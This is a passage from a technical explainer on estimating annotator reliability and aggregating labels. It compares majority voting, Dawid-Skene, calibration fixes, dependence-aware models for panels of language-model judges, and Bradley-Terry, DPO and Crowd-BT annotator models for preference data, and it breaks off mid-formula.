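Li and colleagues ran majority voting, nine other existing methods and a new one of their own on 19 data sets. They concluded that existing methods beat simple baselines only when items have three or fewer labels or the annotators are poor. Some of their results were:

| Method | Mean accuracy | p-value against majority voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 81.96% | |
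| One-coin model | 82.94% | 0.17 |
| GLAD, with item difficulty | 83.05% | 0.03 |
| Dawid-Skene | 83.09% | 0.17 |
| Bayesian classifier combination | 83.52% | 0.07 |
| Li and colleagues' weighted average | 83.52% | 0.02 |

In Li and colleagues' results, seven of the nine existing methods have a higher mean accuracy than majority voting, including four of the five that use confusion matrices. This does not fit well with their conclusion that most models do worse than majority voting and that methods using confusion matrices have a lower mean accuracy.

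The gains are small, and Dawid-Skene's gain is not statistically significant, though a test on 19 data sets can easily miss a difference of one point. Three of the data sets contain the same 2,040 items. The mean also weights every data set equally, whether it has 108 bird photographs or 98,980 tweets about the weather.

The claim about labels per item has even less support. Only the product data has as few as three labels per item. Li and colleagues report that confusion matrices were most successful on facial expressions (about 9 labels per item), bird photographs (about 39) and document relevance (about 5). They attribute this to annotators behaving very differently from one category to another. In the 2017 benchmark, Dawid-Skene also gained 2.7 points on tweets with 20 labels each, from annotators who were right 79% of the time on average.

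The evidence better supports their claim about annotator quality. Dawid-Skene did no better than majority voting on the senses of "president", where all the annotators were more than 95% accurate, but much better on Phrase Detectives, which had many weak players.

### What the gain depends on

Poor annotators give Dawid-Skene room to improve on majority voting only if other annotators are better. Suppose each yes-or-no item gets five labels, two from people who are 90% accurate and three from spammers who guess at random. Majority voting is right 80% of the time, and identifying the spammers and ignoring their labels would raise this to 90%. If all five people were instead 66% accurate, which is the same average, majority voting would be right 78% of the time and no weighting could improve on it.

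The advantage over majority voting usually shrinks as each item gets more labels, because majority voting improves too. On the task of judging the order of events, Snow and colleagues' weighting added an average of 3.4 points across two to ten labels per item. But none of the models in the 2018 comparison beat majority voting on this task with all ten labels, so most of the benefit probably came with fewer.

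The full confusion matrix has an advantage when annotators make one kind of mistake much more often than another. In the product data, annotators decide whether two descriptions refer to the same product. One visible difference rules out a match, but confirming a match means checking every detail, so annotators miss true matches much more often than they report false ones. A "same" label is therefore strong evidence of a match. The F1 score, which combines the share of true matches found with the share of claimed matches that are correct, was 59% for majority voting, 64% for a one-coin model and 72% for Dawid-Skene.

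In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid-Skene also beat majority voting, by six to seven points with three, five or seven labels per item. Its lead fell to 3.0–3.5 points without adversarial annotators and grew to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Real projects would probably see smaller gains, because the simulated annotators made their errors independently, as Dawid-Skene assumes.

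In the same simulation, a simpler rule that weights each annotator's votes by a single reliability score was no better than majority voting when each item had three labels. The paper's explanation for why Dawid-Skene did better is that it estimates a full error profile for each annotator. But each annotator in the main simulation had only one accuracy, so a full profile held no extra information. A more likely reason is that Dawid-Skene can give large weights to good annotators and negative weights to adversarial ones.

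More categories make the full confusion matrix harder to estimate. In one of the 19 data sets, 44 people sorted music into ten genres. Their confusion matrices have 3,960 free entries, but the data set has only 2,945 labels. Li and colleagues found that confusion matrices did relatively badly on this data set. Another data set has the same problem, with 461 people, five categories and fewer than four labels per person.

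They also did badly on a data set of factual claims with three possible answers, where a shortage of labels can't be the reason because the average annotator gave 3,771. Li and colleagues' other explanation is class imbalance, which leaves the rows for rare categories unreliable. But imbalance does not always favour simpler models. Dawid-Skene did well on the product pairs even though only about one in eight is a match, probably because the average annotator saw nearly 20 matches and the mistakes were so lopsided.

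A simpler model can still do worse than majority voting. On document relevance, the one-coin model labelled only 48.2% of items correctly, six percentage points below majority voting, and its accuracy fell as items received more than about four labels.

### Ranking the annotators

Some projects care more about who is accurate than about the labels, for example when deciding whom to rehire. Paun and colleagues scored each annotator by how often they matched a method's estimated labels, then correlated these scores with accuracy on the experts' labels:

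| Method | President | Events | Sentence pairs | Phrase types | 19 known good players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Hierarchical Dawid-Skene | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

On the sentence pairs, Dawid-Skene labels only 2% more items correctly than majority voting, but it estimates the annotators' reliability considerably better. On Phrase Detectives, the hierarchical version labels slightly more phrases correctly than majority voting (89% against 88%), but its estimates of the players' reliability are no better. Paun and colleagues attribute this to a mixed crowd, in which a few excellent players supplied most of the labels and many weaker ones supplied the rest.

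As with the website raters, accuracy alone does not identify the spammers. Seven players admitted to spamming, and their accuracy ranged from about 42% to 74%, while some good players were only about 59% accurate. The confusion matrices are more informative. Dawid-Skene estimated that one confessed spammer had at least a 92% chance of answering "new" whatever the true label was.

More recent work supports the idea that annotators can be judged without an answer key. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) fitted models of annotator ability and item difficulty to six data sets. On most of them, the estimated abilities were highly correlated with those estimated using the true labels. The models were also more consistent at estimating labels across data sets than most alternatives, but not always the most accurate.

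A third goal is to predict how annotators will label in future, and the original model can overfit when used for this. Paun and colleagues hid a fifth of each annotator's labels at a time and measured the probability each model assigned to them. On the small "president" data set, Dawid-Skene did worst of the six models, even though its estimated labels were 99% correct, because it had fitted a separate matrix to each of 34 people who were almost equally good. The hierarchical versions predicted best or nearly best on every data set.

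### How far to trust the probabilities

The older comparisons mostly counted correct labels. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) used 39 data sets labelled by people to test whether the methods' probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that labels given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time.

Treating the share of votes as a probability made majority voting underconfident. If 100 people are each independently right 80% of the time, about 80% of the votes will go to the correct label, even though the majority is almost certain to be right. Dawid-Skene was overconfident, as in the five-item example.

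On the sentence pairs, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 16.9 percentage points for majority voting and 6.8 for Dawid-Skene. Dawid-Skene gets about 93% of these pairs right, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was close to 100%. When 11 language models labelled the pairs instead, majority voting had the smaller gap, at 1.5 points compared with 8.9 for Dawid-Skene. Shared mistakes among the models would explain this, because a large majority is less trustworthy when errors are shared than when they are independent.

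Because the two methods err in opposite directions, Singer and colleagues average their probabilities and then rescale the result using some items with known answers. Across the 39 data sets, this reduced the average gap from 12.0 points for majority voting to 8.5, while rescaling alone reduced it to 10.6. The correction matters most when a project sends uncertain items to an expert or trains a classifier on the probabilities.

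### Choosing a method

Dawid-Skene with pseudo-counts is a sensible default for tasks with two to four possible labels, if each annotator has labelled at least several dozen items, including some from every category. It also runs quickly, taking 1.5 seconds on the product pairs in the 2017 benchmark, whereas GLAD took 15 minutes and was less accurate.

With more categories, or fewer labels per annotator, a hierarchical model or a one-coin model with a prior is likely to be safer. Li and colleagues' weighted average is an example of the latter, giving each annotator one weight and starting everyone with 15 or 30 imaginary labels. Its accuracy rose steeply as they increased this number towards ten and then levelled off, so the exact choice is not critical. It can't give anyone a negative weight, so it is unsuitable for a crowd with many adversarial annotators. If the crowd clearly consists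 of experts and spammers, ordinary Dawid-Skene is probably better than a hierarchical model with a single population, judging by the Phrase Detectives results.

Majority voting is good enough when annotators are similarly accurate. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) studies when it is guaranteed to give the same labels as the best possible rule. For three one-coin annotators and two equally common labels, this holds when no annotator's weight exceeds the sum of the other two. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% just satisfy this condition, because the largest weight is 2.20 and the other two add up to 2.23. The accuracies in the earlier example, 95%, 80% and 70%, do not. Majority voting is the better choice when annotators share too few items for a model to estimate their accuracy.

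If the annotators are all similarly mediocre, the money is better spent on more labels. With annotators who are all 80% accurate and make independent errors, going from three labels per item to five raises the accuracy of majority voting from 89.6% to 94.2%, and no model could achieve that with only the original three. Each additional label tends to help less, however. On the tweets, accuracy rose by about 20 points between one label and ten, and very little between ten and twenty.

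A team that is unsure which method to use can run both and ask an expert to label a random sample of the items that the two methods label differently. Only these items can show which method is more accurate, because both methods give the same label on all the others.

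## What happens when annotators make the same mistakes?

If every annotator makes the same mistake on an item, majority voting and Dawid-Skene both give it the wrong label, and its labels look the same as those of an easy item. Dawid-Skene judges accuracy only by how annotators agree, and agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if they make their errors independently.

In the extreme case, three annotators copy one another and agree on every item, so all three values of $C$ in the agreement-rate formula are 1. The formula then gives each an estimated accuracy of 1, whatever their true accuracy.

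Adding honest annotators may not fix this. Suppose the two labels are equally common, three copiers share answers that are right 60% of the time, and four other people work independently with 80% accuracy. A majority vote of the four alone, with ties broken at random, would be right 90% of the time. With all seven annotators, the majority is right only 76% of the time, because the copiers are outvoted only when all four others disagree with them.

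EM does even worse. Starting from the vote shares, the one-coin model first estimates accuracies of 75% for the copiers and 67% for the others, which gives the three copiers more combined weight than the other four. It converges to the estimate that the copiers are always right and the others are right 56% of the time, so its labels are the copiers' answers, which are right 60% of the time.

Annotators can make the same mistakes without copying each other. If the instructions for rating websites forgot to mention gambling, careful annotators might all mark gambling sites as suitable for children, and anyone who noticed the omission would look unreliable. Some items mislead almost everyone, such as a pair of sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Paid annotators may also collude by sharing answers.

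Differences in item difficulty have a similar but milder effect. In the earlier example, where annotators are 98% accurate on the easy half of the items and 62% accurate on the hard half, the correlation between any two annotators' errors is 0.20, even if they never communicate.

### Nine language models

Many projects now use language models as annotators, often in panels that vote. The models learn from similar data, so they are likely to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how common shared errors were in a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli used three language-inference data sets in which 100 people had labelled each item, and took the most common human answer as correct. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each data set, split equally between those with low, medium and high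 disagreement among people.

The main data set, MNLI, consists of pairs of sentences in which the second may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. Kohli recorded each model's errors as ones and its correct answers as zeros. The average correlation between two models' records was 0.391.

This correlation can be converted into an effective number of independent annotators. If $k$ annotators' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\phi$, the variance of their average is $\frac{\sigma^2}{k}(1 + (k-1)\phi)$. The average of $n$ independent annotators would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

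$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

By this measure, nine models are worth about two independent ones. Five are worth 1.96, and adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Even when the models voted unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli simulated models with the same confusion matrices but independent errors. The simulated models' majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel.

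The simulation allowed each model's accuracy to vary with how much people disagreed about an item, but this explained only 6.8% of the gap. Models from different developers were only slightly less correlated, averaging 0.39 compared with about 0.44 for models from the same developer. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

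Some of these errors may be defensible readings. Of the 51 items that every model got wrong, 36 came from the third of the sample with the most human disagreement, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity does not fully explain the shared errors, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

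Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators on the same data sets. The estimate is rough because Kohli draws labels at random from the 100 available for each item, so it misses any mistakes that particular people tend to share.

### Weighting the models' votes

Kohli then tested whether weighted voting could recover some of the lost accuracy. SNLI is another set of sentence pairs, AlphaNLI is a task of choosing which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and RewardBench is a set of preference comparisons.

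| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from measured accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights from measured error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

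Dawid-Skene does about as well as majority voting. Even weights based on accuracy measured with the answer key barely help, which suggests that poor estimates of accuracy are not the main problem. Weights based on error correlations help on three data sets but lose 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. The best single model clearly beats the panel on three of the four data sets, but finding it requires an answer key.

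The experiment does not establish Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. The effective number describes an average with equal weights, and Kohli did not test the methods that try to model shared errors without an answer key.

### Can the probabilities flag shared mistakes?

A panel whose members make the same mistakes would still be useful if Dawid-Skene's probabilities showed which items to send to a person. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested whether they do on five benchmarks, with panels of 5 to 17 language models. They measured the entropy of each item's probabilities, which is 0 when one label has all the probability and 1 when two labels have half each.

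Averaged over the benchmarks, a wrong majority verdict had higher entropy than a right one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using the plain split of the votes instead of entropy gave 63%. On Chatbot Arena, a set of human preference comparisons, the majority was wrong on 34% of all items and on 22% of the half with the lowest entropy. Low entropy is some evidence that a verdict is right, but not enough to accept the verdict without checking.

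If the same models vote the same way on two items, Dawid-Skene gives both items the same probabilities, so the entropy of those probabilities cannot separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Ba and colleagues propose a risk score that also uses each model's confidence in its vote and, where available, how much that confidence changes when the two responses swap places or the judging criteria change. Among items with identical votes, their score ranked a wrong verdict as riskier than a right one 69% of the time.

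On one Chatbot Arena item, all 17 models chose the wrong response. The score flagged the item because the models' confidence was extremely sensitive to the order of the responses. It could still miss a shared bias that doesn't depend on order, such as a preference for longer responses.

### Ising models

Another approach is to include the dependence in the model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a type of model borrowed from physics. If $v_j$ is 1 when judge $j$ answers "yes" and 0 otherwise, the logarithm of the probability of a set of votes when the true label is $y$ is

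$$\log P(v \mid y) = c_y + \sum_{j} b_{yj}\, v_j + \sum_{j<k} w_{yjk}\, v_j v_k$$

The constant $c_y$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $b_{yj}$ describes how readily judge $j$ answers "yes". A positive coupling $w_{yjk}$ makes it more likely that judges $j$ and $k$ both answer "yes", and a negative one makes it less likely. If all couplings are zero, the model is Dawid-Skene. If the couplings are the same for both true labels, they cancel when we compare the labels using Bayes' rule, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that allow for the dependence. If the couplings differ between the labels, combinations of votes are also evidence about the label.

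Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an example with three judges in which the true probability of "yes" is 4% given one particular set of votes. Assuming that the judges make errors independently gives an estimate of 97%, even with the correct confusion matrices. But these votes occur on only about one item in 400. Across all possible sets of votes, the best rule is right 86.2% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the rule that assumes independence.

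Adding more judges does not always solve this problem. Suppose that on some items whose true label is "yes", most of the judges make the same mistake and answer "no". Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a method that assumes independence can keep mislabelling such items however large the panel is, even if every judge is better than chance.

They also tested the models on real tasks with six language models as judges. The model with separate couplings for each true label was 90% accurate at judging whether a passage answers a question, 79% at detecting toxic comments and 68% at spotting incorrect summaries. A weighted vote that assumed independence was 82%, 72% and 61% accurate on the same tasks. The method needed no labelled items for training.

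But the couplings add many unknowns. Three judges can vote in eight combinations, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, while the model has ten unknowns even if the couplings are the same for both true labels. With six judges, there are 63 numbers and 28 unknowns, or 43 unknowns if each true label has its own couplings. Even then, the votes may not determine a unique answer, since agreement could come from judges recognising the true label or from strong couplings. The proofs assume that the correct parameters are known, and Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open whether their estimation procedure finds them. They suggest checking the fitted model on a small labelled set.

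### CARE

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, attribute shared errors to hidden factors, such as the length of a response, that influence many judges at once. Their method starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' ratings, $\hat\Theta$. An entry of zero in this matrix means that two judges' ratings are unrelated once the other judges' ratings are held fixed. The method approximates the matrix as $S - L$ by minimising

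$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat\Theta - (S - L)\rVert_F^2 + \gamma\big(\lVert S\rVert_1 + \tau \lVert L\rVert_*\big)$$

$S$ contains direct links between pairs of judges, such as two versions of the same model, and the penalty on the sum of its absolute entries sets most of those entries to zero. $L$ contains the effects of the hidden factors, and the penalty on the sum of its singular values keeps its rank low, which keeps the number of factors small.

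True quality is one of the factors, but the split does not show which one. CARE chooses the strongest factor, assuming that quality affects the ratings more than anything else does. If the judges responded mainly to length, CARE would treat length as quality. If the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and his co-authors suggest using a small set of items rated by people or choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly. The second option would not help against a length bias that all the judges share equally.

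The proof that CARE can separate the factors has a similar weakness. It assumes that the factors' effects on the judges are orthogonal, meaning that for any two factors, the products of their effects on each judge add up to zero. If better quality raises every judge's ratings, a length bias can meet this condition only by raising some judges' ratings and lowering others'. The proof allows small departures from this condition, but a strong bias in the same direction for every judge is too large a departure.

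For yes-or-no labels and preference comparisons, a second version uses the links in $S$ to sort the judges into three groups. It assumes that the groups' errors are independent once quality and the hidden factor are fixed, and then applies the tensor decomposition described earlier. Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with panels of 11 to 20 small language models:

| Task | Majority voting | Dawid-Skene | CARE, strongest factor | CARE, three groups |
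| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better response | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP preferences | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Preferred summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

On the two PKU tasks, Dawid-Skene is 15 points less accurate than majority voting. This could have happened because a group of judges with shared errors dominated the estimates, as in the copying example, but the experiment did not test the cause. The three-group version of CARE beats majority voting on all six tasks, while the strongest-factor version does worse than majority voting on three.

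CARE reduces the effect of a shared bias but does not remove it. When the researchers added a fake citation to responses, the average rating changed by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale, while CARE's score changed by 0.23.

CARE did less well in a separate test, when Ahn compared it with other methods in the AGORA experiments. With 50 items, its correlation with human ratings was no higher than the plain mean's, and on the full data sets it was at most 0.016 higher. Those panels had only five judges, which leaves less information for separating the factors.

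### Colluding groups and gold items

Traganitis and Giannakis's method for finding adversaries is better suited to collusion. They simulated 60 annotators, some of whom colluded by giving the same wrong answer on half of the items. As the share of colluders grew, Dawid-Skene's accuracy fell quickly to about 50%. The new method remained accurate until about half of the annotators were colluding. Given one trusted annotator, it tolerated even more colluders.

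In another simulation, when colluders corrupted only a small share of the items, the method put everyone in one group and didn't detect the colluders. The method also assumes that honest annotators err independently, so it can't correct for an item that misleads everyone.

Annotators who make the same mistakes can show the same pattern of agreement as annotators who are right, so all of these methods need an assumption or evidence from outside the labels. Gold items provide such evidence directly. In the copying example, ten gold items would almost certainly expose the copiers, because people who are right 60% of the time have only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten right.

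Rarer mistakes take more gold items to detect. If a panel is unanimously wrong on 5.1% of items, a random set of 20 gold items has a 35% chance of including none of those items, and a set of 60 has a 4% chance. A gold set restricted to items with near-certain answers would probably miss more of the mistakes, because people disagreed on most of the items that all nine of Kohli's models got wrong.

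A shared mistake on a gold item shows that the panel has a blind spot, but not which other items it affects. If the items the panel got wrong have a common feature, such as a long but wrong response, a project can have people relabel the other items with that feature. Otherwise, it can have people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts to estimate how many are wrong.

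## How is reliability estimated from preference comparisons?

A preference comparison has two possible answers, so Dawid-Skene can treat it as a yes-or-no item. This only works if several annotators judge the same pair of responses, and many preference data sets have a single judgement per pair. But comparisons of different pairs are also evidence about each other. If response A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, someone who prefers C to A is probably mistaken, even if nobody else has compared those two. Models of comparisons use this evidence by giving every response a score.

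### The Bradley-Terry model

In the standard model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in GLAD. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the differences add up to 2, so A should beat C 88% of the time. Unlike Dawid-Skene, the model has no true label for each pair. When two scores are close, even a careful annotator is almost equally likely to choose either option.

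Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the model with a question about who is president of South Africa. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources, to another language model's answer, "Jacob Zuma". A reward model generalises from many such comparisons. It is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training maximises the sum of $\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other.

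### The DPO loss

DPO uses the same likelihood but reads the scores from the language model's own probabilities. The formula comes from the usual objective for training a language model with a reward model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty for moving the trained model's probabilities $\pi$ away from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets its strength. The best $\pi$ multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

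$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels in the difference between their scores. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives the DPO loss:

$$-\sum \log \sigma\left( \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

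Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, and training has made the preferred response 20 times more probable and the other response 20 times less probable. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the difference in scores is 0.1 × (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.6, which corresponds to a 65% probability of preferring the first response.

Reward-model training and DPO normally don't account for who made each comparison. Both depend on a score difference, $\Delta$, so the same annotator models can be used in either.

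### Two ways to add an annotator

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, moved the one-coin model to comparisons. In their model, Crowd-BT, annotator $k$ reports the true preference with probability $\eta_k$ and its opposite otherwise:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \eta_k\, \sigma(\Delta) + (1 - \eta_k)\, \sigma(-\Delta)$$

A perfect annotator has an $\eta$ of 1, a spammer 0.5 and a fully adversarial annotator 0. The "true preference" is a random draw from the Bradley-Terry model, so even a perfect annotator sometimes picks the response with the lower score.

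The Boltzmann model instead multiplies the score difference by a reliability $\beta_k$:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_k \Delta)$$

Here a reliable annotator has a $\beta$ of 1, a spammer has a $\beta$ of 0, and an adversarial annotator has a negative $\beta$. In their study of gold questions, Liu and colleagues describe the Boltzmann model and a version of Crowd-BT as two natural ways to represent how much effort annotators put into labelling preference data.

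The two models can agree about an annotator on moderately difficult pairs and disagree on easy ones. The table gives the probability of choosing the response with the higher score:

| Pair | Score difference | Reliable annotator | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Boltzmann, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close | 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| Moderate | 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Easy | 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 95% |

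In Crowd-BT, the annotator gets one easy pair in five wrong, however obvious the answer is, which fits someone who often clicks without reading. In the Boltzmann model, errors concentrate on close pairs, which fits someone who reads both responses but has trouble telling apart responses of similar quality. Easy gold questions would therefore expose the first kind of annotator much faster than the second.

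The models also differ in how much a surprising answer affects the scores. Suppose the current scores favour A by 6 and an annotator chooses B. The slope of the log-likelihood measures how strongly that answer pushes the scores closer together. It is about 1.00 for the plain Bradley-Terry model, 0.48 for the Boltzmann annotator and 0.007 for the Crowd-BT annotator. Under Crowd-BT, the answer is almost certainly a mistake, so it has very little effect. This protects the scores from careless clicks, but if the current scores are badly wrong, the answers that would correct them also have very little effect.

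Both models use one reliability for everything an annotator does, whereas the methods in the next section give each comparison its own.

### Fitting Crowd-BT

Chen and colleagues alternate between improving the scores and improving the reliabilities. They start with $\eta = 1$ for every annotator, so the first scores come from the plain Bradley-Terry model.

A response that has won all its comparisons would get an infinite score. Adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item prevents this. These added wins and losses work like the pseudo-counts in earlier sections.

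Their simulations show that Crowd-BT can judge annotators without repeated labels for the same pair, provided the comparisons connect enough of the items. In one, 100 annotators with an average accuracy of 67% made 4,000 comparisons among 100 items. Crowd-BT put 95.5% of all pairs of items in the right order when each comparison was of a different pair, 89.3% when the comparisons covered only 400 pairs with ten labels each, and 79.3% when they covered 200 pairs with 20 labels each. In all three cases, the estimated annotator accuracies had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true ones.

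*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses EM to fit BBQ, a restricted version of Crowd-BT in which an annotator judges properly with probability $q$ and otherwise flips a fair coin. This is Crowd-BT with $q = 2\eta - 1$, except that $q$ can't be negative, so the model can ignore adversarial annotators but can't reverse their answers. The E-step calculates the probability that each answer was a proper judgement. For an annotator with $q = 0.6$ who chose the lower-scored response, this probability is 53% in the close pair and 0.7% in the easy pair. The M-step estimates $q$ by averaging these probabilities, with pseudo-counts, and updates the scores with each comparison weighted by its probability.

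### Scale and sign

Comparisons do not determine the scores completely. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the differences unchanged, which is harmless.

In the Boltzmann model, doubling every score and halving every $\beta$ also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, because they depend only on the product of the two. The usual remedy is to fix the scale by convention, for example by giving the most reliable annotator a $\beta$ of 1. The choice of scale does not affect the ranking, but it affects a language model trained on the scores. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty $\tau$, so the language model moves further from its starting point.

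The ambiguity in sign is more dangerous. If we reverse the sign of every score and every $\beta$, each product $\beta_k \Delta$ stays the same, so the reversed solution fits the data equally well. The same happens in Crowd-BT if we reverse the scores and replace each $\eta$ with $1 - \eta$. Yes-or-no labels have the same ambiguity, but the consequences are worse here because a policy (the model or agent being trained) would learn from reversed scores to pursue the worst responses.

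In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with an average annotator accuracy of 33%, Crowd-BT put only 10.9% of pairs in the right order. It had recovered the ranking quite well, but in reverse. When they instead initialised each annotator's reliability at their measured accuracy on five gold pairs, Crowd-BT ordered 89.7% of pairs correctly.

### Letting the majority choose the sign

In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in simulated robots that learn from comparisons of their behaviour. Their method trains a neural network to score behaviour and learns a $\beta$ for each annotator at the same time.

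It resolves the sign through its starting point, where every score is zero and every annotator has the same positive $\beta$. The first update is therefore a plain Bradley-Terry step in which all annotators count equally, and the scores move in the direction that most of the informative annotators support. Once the scores differ, $\beta$ rises for annotators who agree with them, stays near zero for spammers and becomes negative for adversarial annotators, whose answers then support the same scores as everyone else's.

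Hosseini and colleagues first tested this without a robot, on simulated comparisons with a known correct reward. They counted a run as successful if the learned scores had a correlation above 0.5 with the correct ones:

| Annotators | Scores start at zero | Large random starting scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 reliable, 1 spammer | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

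When the random starting scores are large, annotators who happen to agree with the random ranking gain influence before the majority can correct it. But the starting scores in this test were unusually large. With starting scores about the size an ordinary neural network would produce, at least 92% of runs still succeeded when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones.

They then tried every possible mixture of reliable, adversarial and spamming annotators in a group of ten. Starting from zero gave the correct sign in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones, even if spammers outnumbered both. When there were as many adversarial annotators as reliable ones, the result was close to chance. The method therefore follows the majority of the informative annotators (those who aren't spammers), and if most of them are adversarial, it confidently learns the reversed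 reward.

If annotators judge separate sets of items and every item has its own independent score, we can reverse the signs of one annotator's item scores and of that annotator's $\beta$ without affecting anyone else. Hosseini and colleagues prove that overlapping comparisons rule this out, so only the shift and a single overall sign remain undetermined once the scale is fixed. Their robot experiments had no overlapping comparisons and relied on the shared neural network to connect the annotators, which the theorem does not cover.

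It worked well in those experiments. With three reliable annotators and one adversarial one, a robot arm learned to sweep an object into a hole with a success rate of about 85%. A method that tries to filter out suspicious comparisons reached about half that rate, and a method that trusted all annotators equally stayed near zero. Training with the true reward reached 100%. The filtering method is not designed for an annotator who is consistently wrong, so this test favours learning a negative $\beta$. The gaps were smaller when a spammer replaced the adversarial annotator.

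An adversarial annotator can be more useful than a spammer. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, labels from two reliable annotators and three spammers led to an average return of 263. Replacing one spammer with an adversarial annotator raised the return to 533. This replacement helped in three of the four cases that Hosseini and colleagues could compare.

They also tried the Crowd-BT formula on the walking task, where it reached a return of about 850, compared with 950 for their own method. Both formulas can represent the simulated annotators exactly, so the difference probably comes from how the two versions were trained. Real people would be harder to separate than these annotators, who were all simulated with a $\beta$ of exactly 1, 0 or −1.

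### BoRaEM

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, developed an EM algorithm for the Boltzmann model called BoRaEM. The difficulty is that $\beta$ and the scores multiply each other inside a logistic function, which leaves no simple formula for updating either. BoRaEM adds an artificial hidden variable for each comparison, which turns the logarithm of the logistic function into a quadratic expression. If $d_i$ is the winner's score minus the loser's in comparison $i$, and $u_i = \beta d_i$, the expression is

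$$\tfrac{1}{2} u_i - \tfrac{1}{2} \kappa_i u_i^2, \qquad \kappa_i = \frac{\tanh(u_i/2)}{2u_i}$$

The E-step calculates $\kappa_i$ from the current estimates, and the M-step treats it as fixed. For given scores, the best $\beta$ for an annotator is then

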